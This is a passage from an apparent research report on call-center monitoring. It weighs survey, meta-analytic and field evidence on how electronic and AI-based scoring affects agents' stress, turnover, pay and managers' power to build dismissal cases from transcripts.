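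The researchers then fitted a path model, which estimates how strongly the answers are related to one another when factors such as age, education, call length and employer are held constant. Agents who found the metrics more reasonable were less exhausted (coefficient −0.29), as were those who saw more developmental use (−0.15).

These coefficients are standardized, so they are measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers spread around the average. If one agent finds the metrics one standard deviation more reasonable than another agent does, the model predicts that her exhaustion will be 0.29 standard deviations lower. On a bell curve, that would move an agent from the 50th percentile of exhaustion to about the 39th. The same difference in developmental use would move her to the 44th.

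Agents who saw more developmental use also found the metrics more reasonable (0.27). Including this indirect link brings the total for developmental use to about −0.23 (−0.15 + 0.27 × −0.29), which corresponds to the 41st percentile. These differences are modest for one agent but would matter across a workforce of 35,000.

A helpful union went with both better monitoring and less exhaustion. In a path model, multiplying the coefficients along each route gives that route's contribution:

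| Route from a more helpful union to less exhaustion | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Through developmental use | 0.255 × −0.147 | −0.037 |
| Through more reasonable metrics | 0.119 × −0.289 | −0.034 |
| Through developmental use, then more reasonable metrics | 0.255 × 0.271 × −0.289 | −0.020 |
| Through neither | | −0.119 |
| Total | | −0.21 |

The two monitoring questions account for less than half of the total. Some of the rest may come from the union's work on schedules or job security.

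Interviews and focus groups with union representatives help explain why unreasonable metrics would be draining. At one company, if a customer called again within 30 days, it counted against the last agent they had spoken to, even if the new call was about something else. Another company penalized technical-support agents for making too many transfers. Such a rule could stop agents from passing on hard calls, but these agents couldn't see customers' bills or take payments, so they had to transfer anyone who wanted to pay a bill. Working harder wouldn't have helped with either measure, since the agents didn't control what was being measured. At a third company, an agent got a misconduct code for saying "service" instead of "services".

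### Why the survey can't prove cause

The survey was cross-sectional, meaning it questioned each agent only once. O'Brady and Doellgast's model assumes that monitoring affects exhaustion, but exhaustion could also affect the answers about monitoring, since a worn-out agent will probably find the same target less reasonable than a rested colleague does. The researchers compared their model with versions that left out one of its links, but that comparison doesn't show in which direction the effects run.

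Something else could also cause both. A harsh supervisor, for example, may exhaust agents by shouting at them and also give them little coaching. Personality could matter too, because some people see their jobs, their unions and their own health more negatively. The researchers found no sign that a single factor like this dominated the answers, but they couldn't rule out a smaller bias.

The low response rate makes the averages doubtful, because agents who are angry about their jobs may be more likely to fill in a survey about stress. The links between answers are less sensitive to this bias, but it can still distort them. Respondents resembled American customer service workers in sex and broadly in race, but they were older. Most of them also left at least one question blank, so the model relied on statistical methods for incomplete data.

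The model also has no measure of how intensively each agent was monitored, so it can't show whether an agent would be better off with kinder use of the same monitoring or with less monitoring.

It is also hard to isolate the effect of monitoring by comparing companies. In the two companies with the least stress, about a third of respondents reported very high stress, compared with over 60 percent in most of the others. Doellgast and O'Brady found that employers with less stress made more use of monitoring to develop agents' skills, but they also provided more training, and their agents had less fear of layoffs. Abuse from customers may matter even more. Among agents with very high stress, 73 percent often experienced it, compared with 27 percent of those with low stress.

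### What the pooled studies add

Meta-analyses find that monitoring is associated with somewhat more stress. Ravid and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 across 21 samples. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found a correlation of 0.11 across 34 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*.

The second figure averages workplace studies, where the correlation was 0.16, with laboratory studies, where it was zero. The stakes in laboratories are often trivial. In one experiment, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. A correlation of 0.16 means that about 55 percent of the more monitored half of workers would have above-average stress, compared with 45 percent of the less monitored half. But most of the workplace studies only compared people under different amounts of monitoring, so they share many of the weaknesses of the American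 survey.

The results for job satisfaction are weaker. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of −0.10, while Ravid and colleagues found −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Kalischko and Riedl (2021), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, counted results instead of pooling them. Satisfaction was higher under monitoring in five studies, lower in three and no different in three. The results for stress were more consistent, with 13 showing more stress under monitoring, two showing less and five showing no effect. Several of the studies found that monitoring was less stressful when employers had announced it thoroughly.

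We can't tell from the meta-analyses whether developmental monitoring is less stressful than other kinds. None of the studies that Ravid and colleagues pooled had measured stress under developmental monitoring, and Siegel and colleagues had too few such studies to analyze. Ravid and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that people tend to find monitoring stressful whatever its characteristics. The evidence that developmental monitoring is less stressful still comes mainly from surveys of agents.

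Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring for appraisal or to prevent losses was associated with worse attitudes toward the job and the employer (−0.20), while developmental monitoring was associated with better ones (0.20). But the second figure comes from only three studies, and its margin of error runs from −0.26 to 0.61.

Monitoring's correlation with stress was 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 when it didn't, which seems to contradict the idea that feedback is a resource. However, all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from workplaces, so the gap may have little to do with feedback. Siegel and colleagues also suggest that the information these systems display, such as the amount of work done so far, may not help workers do their jobs better.

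### AI feedback as coaching and as evaluation

Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes how much an employer's rules can change workers' experience of the same kind of software. The nonprofit spoke to customer service agents in India whose software analyzed their calls and chats and suggested solutions while they worked. The software also warned them when a conversation sounded emotionally charged, or prompted them to speak more quietly or slowly.

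Some employers told agents to treat these prompts as suggestions, while others expected agents to follow them in all but extreme circumstances. Agents in both groups had seen the software make mistakes, but those who could ignore it felt more in control of the service they gave. In terms of the demands–resources model, an agent who can dismiss a wrong suggestion loses a few seconds, but an agent who has to follow it must choose between serving the customer badly and disobeying her employer.

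When employers used the assessments only for coaching, agents could consider what had happened on the call and adopt the advice that made sense. In performance evaluations, that context often disappeared and the results seemed arbitrary. Workers in Pannini and Benassi's British survey felt less negative about AI scoring where they could easily get a score corrected, which fits this pattern.

The Indian agents also named some benefits. The software filled in callers' details automatically, which they said reduced eye strain and wrist and hand injuries from constant typing. This could be a real gain, since 43 percent of the workers in the American survey had suffered a repetitive stress injury. But agents spent less time working out callers' problems and how to fix them. Many of the workers Partnership on AI spoke to, in call centers and elsewhere, welcomed the easier work, while many others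 would have preferred more of a challenge.

These are workers' own accounts. Employers who trust their agents to overrule software probably also treat them better in other ways, which weakens the comparison.

### Harder calls

AI can also affect agents' wellbeing without monitoring them, by changing which calls reach them. In *Angry callers, complex calls*, Isaacs (2026) interviewed O'Brady about his more recent research in North American call centers. O'Brady said that AI service bots now handle the simple requests, so agents spend most of their time on complicated ones. Companies have also made it harder to reach a person, so customers are often angry by the time they reach one.

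To see how much automating simple calls could change an agent's day, suppose she talks for 300 minutes a day and a fifth of her calls are hard. A bot then handles three-quarters of the simple calls, and the center cuts staff so that the remaining agents are as busy as before.

| Invented example | Before the bot | After the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Simple calls a day, 4 minutes each | 40 | about 17 |
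| Hard calls a day, 14 minutes each | 10 | about 17 |
| Share of talking time spent on hard calls | 47 percent | 78 percent |
| Average handle time | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |

The agent now takes two-thirds more hard calls, with fewer easy ones in between. Her average handle time has risen by half, although she works exactly as she did before. The old target of 6 minutes was reasonable before the bot arrived, but it no longer is, because if her manager keeps it, she will have to finish each hard call in 8 minutes instead of 14.

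O'Brady said that many agents are on medication and that more are taking stress leave, but he gave no figures. He attributed this partly to harder calls, though AI scrutiny of agents' work has also increased. He also said managers who want to fire someone can now use AI transcripts to find every mistake that person has made, which could frighten even good agents.

Angry callers are not new. In the 2017 survey, about 80 percent of agents said customers often blamed them for things beyond their control. The calls that bots take over aren't necessarily restful for agents. In one of the studies Doellgast and O'Brady review, agents who saw their work as repetitive were more exhausted. So some agents might prefer the harder calls if they get the training and time to deal with them.

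### Can software relieve stress by spotting it?

Some vendors present AI monitoring as a remedy for stress. *Serving Customers Well Requires Agents to Be Well*, a trade-press article from destinationCRM, describes systems that track agents' health in near real time and recommend breaks. Such a system would help only if it detected stress reliably and someone then did something useful about it.

The best evidence on detection comes from a 2026 study of 18 agents at a city government's call center in South Korea. According to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Your Call Center Rep Is Emotionally Exhausted*, the agents wore Fitbits for a month and typed on tablets that recorded the force and rhythm of their keystrokes, while sensors beside them measured temperature and carbon dioxide. They also rated their stress from one to five after every call, giving more than 7,400 ratings in total. As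 Isaacs' interview would suggest, long calls with unresolved problems were especially stressful, and so were calls in which agents had to explain things repeatedly.

The center's ordinary call records predicted these ratings better than heart rate and movement did. The records included each call's length and topic and what the agent typed during it. A center could therefore estimate stress from data it already has, without putting sensors on agents or using software that guesses emotions from voices. That is encouraging, because such software did badly on short answers and many agents in southern China ignored its alerts.

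Agents reacted to stress in very different ways. Some went quiet after a hard call, while others typed harder or left their desks. Models fitted to one person did better than general ones, but only after about 300 calls. The agents rated an average of about 410 calls each in the month, so a personal model would have needed around three weeks of ratings. A center with high turnover would have to keep collecting ratings for new agents.

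Even fairly accurate software for detecting stressful calls would raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 calls are very stressful, and the software flags 8 of them along with 9 of the other 90. More than half of its 17 alerts would be false. If each alert came with a five-minute break, the agent would get 85 minutes of breaks for every 100 calls, which take a little over five hours at the typical handle time of 190 seconds. Few centers would pay for that much break time. Without the breaks, the alerts would be of little use to the agent, who usually knows already when a call is stressful.

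The Korean study did not test whether acting on the predictions makes anyone less stressed. Some agents said that rating their own stress made them more aware of their feelings going into the next call, but they might feel differently about a software prediction shown to their manager. They could reasonably fear that the manager would see them as unable to cope, and they would then have to hide their stress from the software as well as from the customer.

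The researchers therefore argue that only the agent should see the predictions, and that firms should never use the data to evaluate individuals. NYU Tandon School of Engineering reports that they also see a use for combined data, which could reveal problems that affect everyone. This seems more promising than individual alerts. If the records show that one type of complaint regularly leads to long, unresolved calls, the firm can fix the cause, let agents settle the complaint themselves, or schedule more time after such calls. Over 70 percent of the agents in the 2017 survey said they didn't get enough time between calls, and a center can act on that without estimating anyone's emotions.

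## Does monitoring make workers leave?

Some agents quit because the work wears them out, and firms dismiss others. Monitoring could increase both kinds of departure by making the job more stressful and by giving managers a record of every mistake. Call centers that monitor closely lose more agents, but they also tend to pay less and give agents less say over their work, so it is hard to tell how many of the departures monitoring causes.

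### Counting departures

The turnover rate is the number of people who leave in a year divided by the number of jobs. A center with 100 jobs and 50 departures has a rate of 50 percent, but that doesn't necessarily mean half the staff left. Eighty agents may have stayed all year while the other 20 jobs changed hands two or three times each.

Batt and colleagues surveyed American call centers in 2003, interviewing 62 percent of the managers they contacted. Annual turnover averaged about a third of the workforce. About 15 percent of workers quit each year, which was less than half of all turnover, and firms dismissed or laid off another 12 percent. Most of the other leavers retired or moved to better jobs elsewhere in the company. Quits and dismissals can be hard to separate, since an agent who expects to be fired may resign first.

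The typical center in the 17-country survey by Holman and colleagues had a lower turnover rate, 20 percent, and national figures ranged from 4 percent in Austria to 40 percent in India. These figures may be too low. The researchers found most of the centers through employers' associations, whose members are probably better run than average, and they thought some managers had given conservative estimates.

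### Monitoring often comes with low pay

An *ILR impact brief* on call-center ownership describes monitoring as part of a business strategy. In-house centers typically compete on service, so they pay more, monitor little and let agents help solve problems. Outsourced centers compete on cost, and they monitor agents closely and give them little freedom to decide how to do the work.

The American survey covers six types of center, which makes it a little easier to separate monitoring from pay:

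| Type of center | Share of the day monitored | Typical annual pay | Quits per year | Dismissals per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving large businesses | 36 percent | $45,100 | 12 percent | 8 percent |
| Business and IT services | 54 percent | $42,000 | 17 percent | 9 percent |
| Telecommunications | 51 percent | $31,800 | 10 percent | 9 percent |
| Financial services | 45 percent | $30,800 | 16 percent | 6 percent |
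| Retail | 37 percent | $25,000 | 23 percent | 16 percent |
| Outsourced | 73 percent | $25,500 | 26 percent | 17 percent |

Outsourced centers monitored workers the most and had the highest turnover. But turnover was almost as high at retail centers, which monitored about as little as centers serving large businesses. Retail and outsourced centers both paid about $25,000, and more than half their agents were part-time or temporary. Low pay and insecure contracts, rather than monitoring, could explain much of their turnover.

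Telecommunications centers are the opposite case. In 23 unionized centers that served households and small businesses, managers monitored agents for 55 percent of the day, and only 4 percent of managers said agents had much freedom to choose their own breaks. Yet just 5 percent of agents quit each year. These centers paid $40,000, and nine in ten offered a pension. Agents evidently put up with a lot of monitoring if the job is otherwise worth keeping.

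Batt and colleagues also ranked all the centers on an index of training, education, discretion, teamwork, pay and permanent jobs. The annual quit rate was 23 percent in the bottom quarter of centers and 9 percent in the top quarter. The index doesn't include monitoring, though centers near the bottom may well have monitored agents more.

### Comparing similar jobs

Holman and colleagues compared centers that gave agents similar amounts of discretion. They measured monitoring by how often managers listened to calls or gave agents feedback, so an agent timed by software all day could still count as lightly monitored.

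| Typical quit rate | Monitored less than monthly | Monthly to weekly | A few times a week to daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low discretion | 7 percent | 10 percent | 15 percent |
| Moderate discretion | 3 percent | 8 percent | 10 percent |
| High discretion | 0 percent | 5 percent | 7 percent |

At every level of discretion, the most closely monitored centers had a quit rate 7 or 8 percentage points higher than the least monitored ones. Discretion made a similar difference. Only 13 percent of centers combined low discretion with frequent monitoring, but they employed 36 percent of the agents.

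The gap of 7 or 8 points probably overstates the effect of monitoring, because the table doesn't adjust for pay or country. India, for example, had the most intensive monitoring and the highest turnover, but agents there also had plenty of other jobs to move to because the industry was growing fast. Across groups of countries, more frequent monitoring went with slightly lower turnover. Turnover was 23 percent in Brazil, India, Poland, South Africa and South Korea, where centers typically monitored at least weekly, and 25 percent in Britain, Canada, Ireland and the United States, where they typically monitored every two weeks.

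Batt, Colvin and Keefe (2002) found that electronic monitoring predicted higher quit rates in telecommunications workplaces, even after controlling for relative wages, union representation and other employment practices.

Rosemary Batt and Alexander Colvin extended this work in a 2011 study using two national surveys of senior managers, which covered telecommunications call centers in 1998 and call centers in all industries in 2003. According to *An Employment Systems Approach to Turnover* (2012), a summary from Cornell University's Center for Advanced Human Resource Studies, centers with intensive monitoring and commission pay had more quits and dismissals. Those with higher relative pay, pensions, full-time jobs, promotion from within and more discretion had fewer of both.

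Monitoring is associated with a higher quit rate, similar to the pattern for dismissals. This suggests that some agents leave by choice and that monitoring does more than help managers find poor performers, which would mainly raise dismissals. According to the summary, even good performers may take constant monitoring as a sign of distrust. However, the summary groups monitoring with commission pay and gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to monitoring alone.

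The benchmarking report is also probably based on the 2003 survey, so the American studies don't independently confirm one another. And turnover can lead to more monitoring. C&P Telephone listened to twice as many calls from new operators as from experienced ones, so a center that keeps losing people would monitor more because it has more beginners. Monitoring probably makes some agents leave, but the evidence is too weak to reliably estimate how many.

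### What a departure costs the employer

A firm may choose to monitor agents even when it knows that monitoring drives them away. Managers in the American survey put the cost of recruiting, screening and training one new agent at $4,300 on average, ranging from $3,000 in outsourced and retail centers to $6,000 in IT centers and those serving large businesses.

New agents also get less done. Managers thought it took 11 weeks to become proficient in an outsourced center and 21 weeks in one serving large businesses. Holman and colleagues assume, as a rough guide, that a new agent is half as productive as an experienced one during this time. Applying that assumption to the American figures gives the full cost of a replacement:

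| | Outsourced | Serving large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting, screening and training | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Output lost while learning | $2,700 | $9,100 |
| Total cost of one replacement | $5,700 | $15,100 |
| Total as a share of annual pay | 22 percent | 34 percent |
| Productivity gain that would pay for 10 more departures per 100 agents | 2.2 percent | 3.4 percent |

To see where the last row comes from, suppose closer monitoring leads 10 more agents a year to leave an outsourced center with 100 agents. Replacing them costs $57,000, or 2.2 percent of the center's $2.55 million payroll. If monitoring also raises agents' productivity by more than 2.2 percent, the center can handle the same calls with fewer people and save more than it spends on replacements. It would still have to pay for the monitoring.

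That is a modest gain to require, given that better coaching cut handle times by about 9 percent at the European company whose trainers used AI to analyze calls. The low requirement helps explain why a cost-cutting firm might tolerate losing half its staff every year. Replacing an agent costs the firm less when the job is simple and badly paid, so tight control costs least in the jobs that are already the worst.

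If agents shorten calls by transferring the hard ones, though, the firm pays for extra departures and gets little in return. The table also leaves out any customers lost to poor service and the time supervisors spend dealing with constant departures. Batt and colleagues cite a study of 64 consumer call centers within one company. Centers with more training, more discretion and greater use of sales incentives gave better service and earned more, even after the researchers accounted for labor and operating costs.

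Current estimates of replacement costs are higher but less reliable. Vonage's *Call center agent attrition* puts the cost at $10,000 to $20,000 or more per agent, including lost productivity. For an agent paid $40,000, that would raise the break-even gain for 10 more departures to between 2.5 and 5 percent. Vonage sells call-center software, so it has an interest in making turnover look expensive, and it doesn't explain its figures.

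### Does turnover weed out poor matches?

Some turnover is useful. Neither the employer nor the agent can be sure in advance that the job will suit her, and if it doesn't, both may be better off if she leaves soon. Monitoring could speed this up, because a manager who hears more calls learns sooner who is struggling. On this view, high turnover in closely monitored centers is partly selection that happens after hiring. Outsourced centers hired about 45 percent of applicants, compared with 23 percent in telecommunications, so they probably took on more people who didn't suit the work.

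Turnover in the outsourced centers doesn't appear to have been mostly quick sorting, because by a rough estimate more than half of the agents who left had over a year's experience. Annual turnover was 51 percent, and 39 percent of agents had less than a year's experience. A center with 100 jobs that isn't growing would therefore hire 51 people a year, and since only 39 of its agents would be that new, 12 of the last 51 hired would already have left. Those 51 were hired six months ago on average, so if recruits leave at a steady pace, about 24 of them will be gone within a year of being hired. The other 27 will leave later, long after the 11 weeks it takes to become proficient.

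Batt and Colvin found that both quits and dismissals were associated with lower customer satisfaction, according to the Center for Advanced Human Resource Studies. Sorting should have the opposite effect, particularly when the firm chooses who leaves. Their explanation is that any departure disrupts the work and breaks up relationships between colleagues.

This is good evidence that more turnover is not generally better, but it doesn't prove that every dismissal does harm. Bad management could cause both high turnover and unhappy customers, and angry customers may themselves drive agents away. A firm may still gain by dismissing a few agents who are plainly unsuited to the job.

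### An AI assistant that helped keep new agents

In 2025, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond published the best-known study of AI and turnover among support agents, which they had released as a working paper in 2023. They tested an assistant that suggested what agents could write to customers, not software that scores agents.

According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting for it. CFO Dive, a trade publication, reports from the working paper that the data covered 5,179 agents and that the assistant raised productivity, measured as customer issues resolved per hour, by 13.8 percent.

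Newer agents gained the most from the assistant, performing about as well with it as more senior colleagues, while the most skilled and experienced agents gained little, according to HR Dive. The researchers suggested that the software had learned the good agents' habits from their conversations and passed them on to everyone else.

Agents with the assistant were also less likely to quit, and the drop came from newer workers staying, according to technology commentator Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) account of the study. Customers were also friendlier and less likely to ask for a supervisor. In *Generative AI boost can boost productivity without replacing workers*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), the research team says it doesn't know for sure why agents stayed. But a beginner who can answer questions and hears less abuse has fewer reasons to leave.

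The assistant's effect on turnover is harder to establish than its effect on productivity. Researchers can measure productivity by comparing the issues an agent resolves before and after she gets the assistant. But she can leave only once, so to measure turnover they have to compare her with other agents. If managers gave the assistant first to teams that were already more stable, this comparison would overstate how much the assistant reduces turnover.

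The assistant also used an early version of the technology. PC Gamer's *Study claims that when a company's tech support adopted ChatGPT its staff* calls it a customized ChatGPT, but dates its introduction to late 2020 or early 2021, well over a year before ChatGPT came out. Today's models could give better suggestions, though AI service bots may also have taken over many of the easy questions that beginners used to learn from.

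Newer assistants don't help everyone either. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, divided the agents into five groups. With the assistant, three groups replied between 6 and 13 percent faster, but one replied 9 percent slower. The share of that group's customers who came back within ten minutes also rose by 3.5 percentage points. An assistant that hinders agents' work seems unlikely to encourage them to stay in the job.

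### Turnover under automated scoring

No published study appears to have measured quits or dismissals before and after a center began scoring every call with AI. The assistant's success is weak evidence about scoring, because help with a difficult customer makes the job easier, while a score may only add pressure. Scoring could reduce quits if managers used it to coach beginners. It could also increase dismissals, even if agents didn't mind being scored, because managers can search the transcripts for grounds to fire someone.

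Industry averages can't show whether monitoring makes workers leave. Vonage puts annual turnover at 30 to 45 percent, and Batt and colleagues reported analysts' estimates of 30 to 50 percent in 2004. These figures show no surge, but ranges this wide could easily hide a change of several percentage points, and they don't separate quits from dismissals.

The field trials of AI feedback were too small to show whether it makes workers quit. If automated scoring raised the annual quit rate from 15 to 20 percent, a trial would need to follow about 900 agents with scoring and 900 without it for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. The debt-collection trial had 265 agents and lasted a month, and the European training study had 147 agents. A large outsourcing company could run a big enough trial by introducing scoring to randomly chosen agents at different times, and its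 personnel records should already show who quit and who was dismissed.

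## Does automated scoring shift power inside the firm?

A low score can lead to a coaching session or a dismissal, so an agent's fate depends on who controls the score. That control consists of choosing what counts as a good call, seeing the results, overruling a score, and deciding what happens to the agent's pay and job. Automation changes some of this more than the rest:

| | People score a few calls | Software scores every call |
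|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | Central management, often with the client firm | The same people, within the limits of the vendor's software |
| Who sees the results | Mainly the reviewer, team leader and agent | Potentially any manager with access to the dashboard |
| Who can overrule a score | The reviewer or team leader | Whoever management authorizes, if they have time |
| Who decides on pay and dismissal | Managers | Managers, with far more evidence to choose from |

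Agents had little formal control even before automated scoring. Their main protection was that nobody heard most of their calls, and they lose that protection when software scores every call.

### Team leaders and quality reviewers

Team leaders have often bent the rules. Woodcock's supervisors sent good sellers home early and logged games as "training". They could do this because their own bosses saw little more than totals. Automated call scoring lets senior managers examine individual calls without going through the team leader. In a statement to the US Senate, Ameenah Salaam of the Communications Workers of America (CWA) described tools that measure tone of voice, speaking pace and adherence to scripts, and send flags to managers' live dashboards.

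The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline describes software that drafts a development plan for each agent, which a supervisor checks and uses for coaching. This saves the supervisor time, but she starts from the software's assessment of the agent instead of her own.

Team leaders still decide which numbers to act on. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 workers at the British telecommunications company BT and Teleperformance, a large outsourcing firm, in Britain and Greece. Rhys, who worked at BT, said that supervisors would "chop and change" what they monitored, and that a bored manager might pick a new statistic to watch.

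Joe, a former BT supervisor, said that much of the pressure came from higher up. When the directors decided something was a problem, supervisors had to put all their effort into it, and the priority changed every month. If software does the scoring, directors can change a criterion once and it will apply to every call, without relying on hundreds of supervisors to comply. Central management therefore probably gains more from automation than team leaders do.

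Quality reviewers lose the most control, since they no longer choose which calls to mark or how to mark them. They could still check the software and hear agents' appeals, which could take more time than their old job. Suppose a center has 100 agents who each take 1,600 calls a month. Marking five calls per agent by hand, at ten minutes each, takes about 83 hours a month. If software scores all 160,000 calls and agents challenge 1 percent of the results, reviewing those challenges at the same pace takes about 267 hours. A center that bought the software to cut its reviewers wouldn't have enough of them to offer agents a real appeal.

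### Vendors and client firms

A software vendor has no say in whether a call center fires someone, but it influences what managers notice. *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (Christl, 2023), a study of call-center software, gives one example, the display of waiting calls on agents' screens. According to Dencik and colleagues, Christl likened this display to a "virtual whip".

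Firms may also get these functions without seeking them. The German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung found that AI management tools are spreading through European service industries largely because vendors build them into software that firms already use. A vendor can also change agents' scores by replacing its language model, because some models score calls much more accurately than others.

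Researchers have less evidence about the client firms that hire outsourced centers. These clients often see quality scores already, and subcontractors monitor agents heavily partly to satisfy them. If software scores every call, a client such as a bank could demand all the scores and check the subcontractor's claims against them. The subcontractor's managers would then have less freedom to excuse a low score, even if they thought the agent had done well.

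### Can firms pay less when they see more?

Closer monitoring may also affect how much a firm has to pay its workers. An efficiency wage is pay above the going rate that a firm offers because it makes workers more productive. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) gives the best-known explanation. In its model, firms can't easily see who is shirking, or putting in less effort than the job requires. A worker who could immediately find an equally good job would lose nothing by being fired, so she would shirk. The firm therefore pays her enough to make the job worth keeping.

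She works properly if the expected cost of being caught is at least as large as the effort she would save:

*q* × (value of having the job − value of being unemployed) ≥ *e*

While she works, she is better off than an unemployed person by *w* − *e* − *z* a year. That advantage doesn't last forever, because she might leave the job anyway, and an unemployed person might find one. Dividing by *a* + *b* + *r* allows for this and for her preference for money now. Rearranging then gives the no-shirking condition:

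*w* ≥ *z* + *e* + *e*(*a* + *b* + *r*)/*q*

- *w* is the annual wage.
- *z* is what she would get in unemployment benefits.
- *e* is what a year of proper effort costs her, in dollars.
- *q* is how quickly the firm catches shirkers. If *q* is 2 a year, it takes six months on average.
- *a* is how quickly unemployed people find jobs, measured in the same way.
- *b* is how quickly workers lose or leave their jobs for reasons other than shirking.
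- *r* is the annual rate at which she discounts the future.

Suppose benefits are $15,000 a year, effort costs her $5,000, unemployed people take six months on average to find work (*a* = 2), *b* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.05.

| Average time to catch a shirker (invented example) | *q* | Lowest wage that prevents shirking |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 | $31,750 |
| Six months | 2 | $25,875 |
| One month | 12 | $20,979 |
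| No time at all | Infinite | $20,000 |

Better detection can therefore cut a worker's pay by a third even though she works as hard as before. But most of that loss comes from the first improvements in detection. Call centers have timed their agents for decades, so they may already have removed most of the premium for not sitting idle. AI scoring mainly helps them detect careless or rude conversations, which were harder to find.

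If all firms detected shirking faster, increased hiring would partly offset the fall in wages. Cheaper labor would lead firms to hire more people, so the unemployed would find jobs sooner and workers would fear dismissal less. If *a* doubled to 4, the lowest wage in the one-month row would rise from $20,979 to $21,813. People with jobs would still earn less than under slow detection, but some unemployed people would gain by finding work.

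The model also treats effort as all or nothing. In Skott and Guy (2007), in *A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change*, workers choose how hard to work, and firms get better at monitoring one group but not the other. One example is truck drivers, whose bosses used to have only a vague idea of where they were but can now track them by satellite. Skott and Guy simulated a tenfold rise in a number representing how well firms can monitor one group:

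| How easily firms can substitute one group for the other | Monitored workers' effort | Monitored workers' pay | Other workers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately easily | +60 percent | +29 percent | +33 percent |
| Less easily | +53 percent | +4 percent | +51 percent |
| Hardly at all | +36 percent | −43 percent | +82 percent |

In Skott and Guy's simulations, the monitored group always works harder, but its pay depends on whether firms can use the extra work. Suppose a company needs a fixed number of technicians for every thousand calls. If each agent handles more calls, the company needs fewer agents unless it also hires technicians, so agents' pay falls and technicians' pay rises. Skott and Guy think the cases where it is harder to substitute one group of workers for the other are more realistic. The simulations use assumed values, so they show what could happen rather than what did.

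### What tests of the wage prediction found

Evidence is mixed on whether firms pay workers less when they supervise them more closely. Ewing and Payne (1999), in *The Trade-Off Between Supervision and Wages*, found in a long-running survey of young Americans that people in larger work groups, where shirking is harder to spot, earned more. But large groups are more common at large employers, which may pay well for other reasons. Leonard (1987), in *Carrots and Sticks*, found little evidence that firms with more supervisors per worker pay less.

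Georgiadis (2006), in *Is there a Wage-Supervision Trade-Off?*, tested the predicted trade-off between pay and supervision on a British workplace survey and explained why it is hard to estimate. One likely difficulty is that firms choose both pay and supervision. A firm where mistakes are very expensive has reason to pay well and supervise workers closely, which can hide the trade-off.

Strobl and Walsh's *Estimating the Shirking Model with Variable Effort* shows that, in theory, closer monitoring can either raise or lower wages when effort can vary. Closer monitoring lets a firm demand more effort, but the firm has to pay workers for it. In the invented example, if the firm catches shirkers within a month but demands effort that costs the worker $8,000 instead of $5,000, the lowest wage rises from $20,979 to $24,567. A laboratory experiment in Dittrich and Kocher's *Monitoring and Pay* (2006)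 gave results broadly in line with a model in which pay and monitoring rise together.

*Money or Monitoring* (2025) reports a field experiment that tested pay and monitoring separately among newly hired workers at a Chinese electric car maker. Some workers received a one-time bonus that raised their total pay over three months by about 16 percent. In a separate part of the experiment, inspectors made extra visits to randomly chosen workstations, which already received about 11 five-minute visits a week.

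The extra visits raised managers' ratings of the workers, but the workers were also more likely to quit. With bonuses, people worked longer hours and quit less, but their ratings didn't clearly improve. The bonuses paid for themselves, while the extra monitoring cost more than it gained, mainly because the company had to recruit and train replacements. This is stronger evidence that monitoring makes people leave than the call-center surveys provide, although it comes from a factory.

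It also points to something missing from the Shapiro–Stiglitz model, where workers dislike effort but don't mind being watched. If constant scoring bothered an agent as much as losing $2,000 a year, every wage in the invented example would have to be $2,000 higher. In the one-month row, that would cancel about two-fifths of the saving from catching shirkers within a month instead of six. Automated scoring could plausibly lower pay, but that isn't established, because the experiment didn't test whether the company could cut wages after it increased monitoring, and none of these tests involved AI or call centers.

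### Building a case from the transcripts

The effect on dismissals is clearer. In unionized North American centers, the employer needs just cause to fire an agent. O'Brady told Isaacs that after a bad call, a manager used to suggest that the agent wasn't qualified, and the union would reply that the company had trained her badly, or that she'd had a bad week after a good year. Now a manager who wants to get rid of her, perhaps because she complained about working conditions or took a lot of leave, can search AI transcripts for every mistake.

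Suppose an agent mishandles 2 percent of her 1,600 monthly calls, which is 32 a month or 384 a year. A reviewer who listened to five random calls a month would find about one of them in a year. To find them all, a reviewer would have to listen for about 84 hours a month, at the typical handle time of 190 seconds. Software can search the transcripts in a fraction of that time, and the manager can put the 20 worst calls in a file.

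All 20 mistakes are real, which makes the file persuasive. O'Brady says that arbitrators, who rule on disputed dismissals, often don't see from such evidence that the employer was targeting someone. A colleague might mishandle twice as many calls, but nobody has searched her calls. To recognize selective use, an arbitrator would need to know when the search began, how many calls it covered, and what the same search would find for other agents. A company that scores every call has the data to answer the last question, but the union has to get access to it.

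O'Brady gives no figures, so we don't know how often this happens. Employers were already using records selectively before they had AI transcripts, but AI greatly reduces the work involved. Sian, a BT worker, told Dencik and colleagues in 2022 or early 2023 that someone senior in human resources had been frank about managers who had it in for a worker: "they'll find some way on the system to work you out". The remark is secondhand, but it resembles Michael's account of the fundraiser whose frozen screen was treated as "fraud". *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies the related question of how employers use workplace technology against union organizing.

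Selective dismissals could also cost the firm money. An agent who thinks her manager can fire her no matter how well she works has less reason to work well. The Shapiro–Stiglitz model represents this risk as a higher *b*. If *b* rose from 0.3 to 0.8 in the invented example, a firm that takes six months to catch shirkers would have to pay $1,250 more.

### Control over where people work

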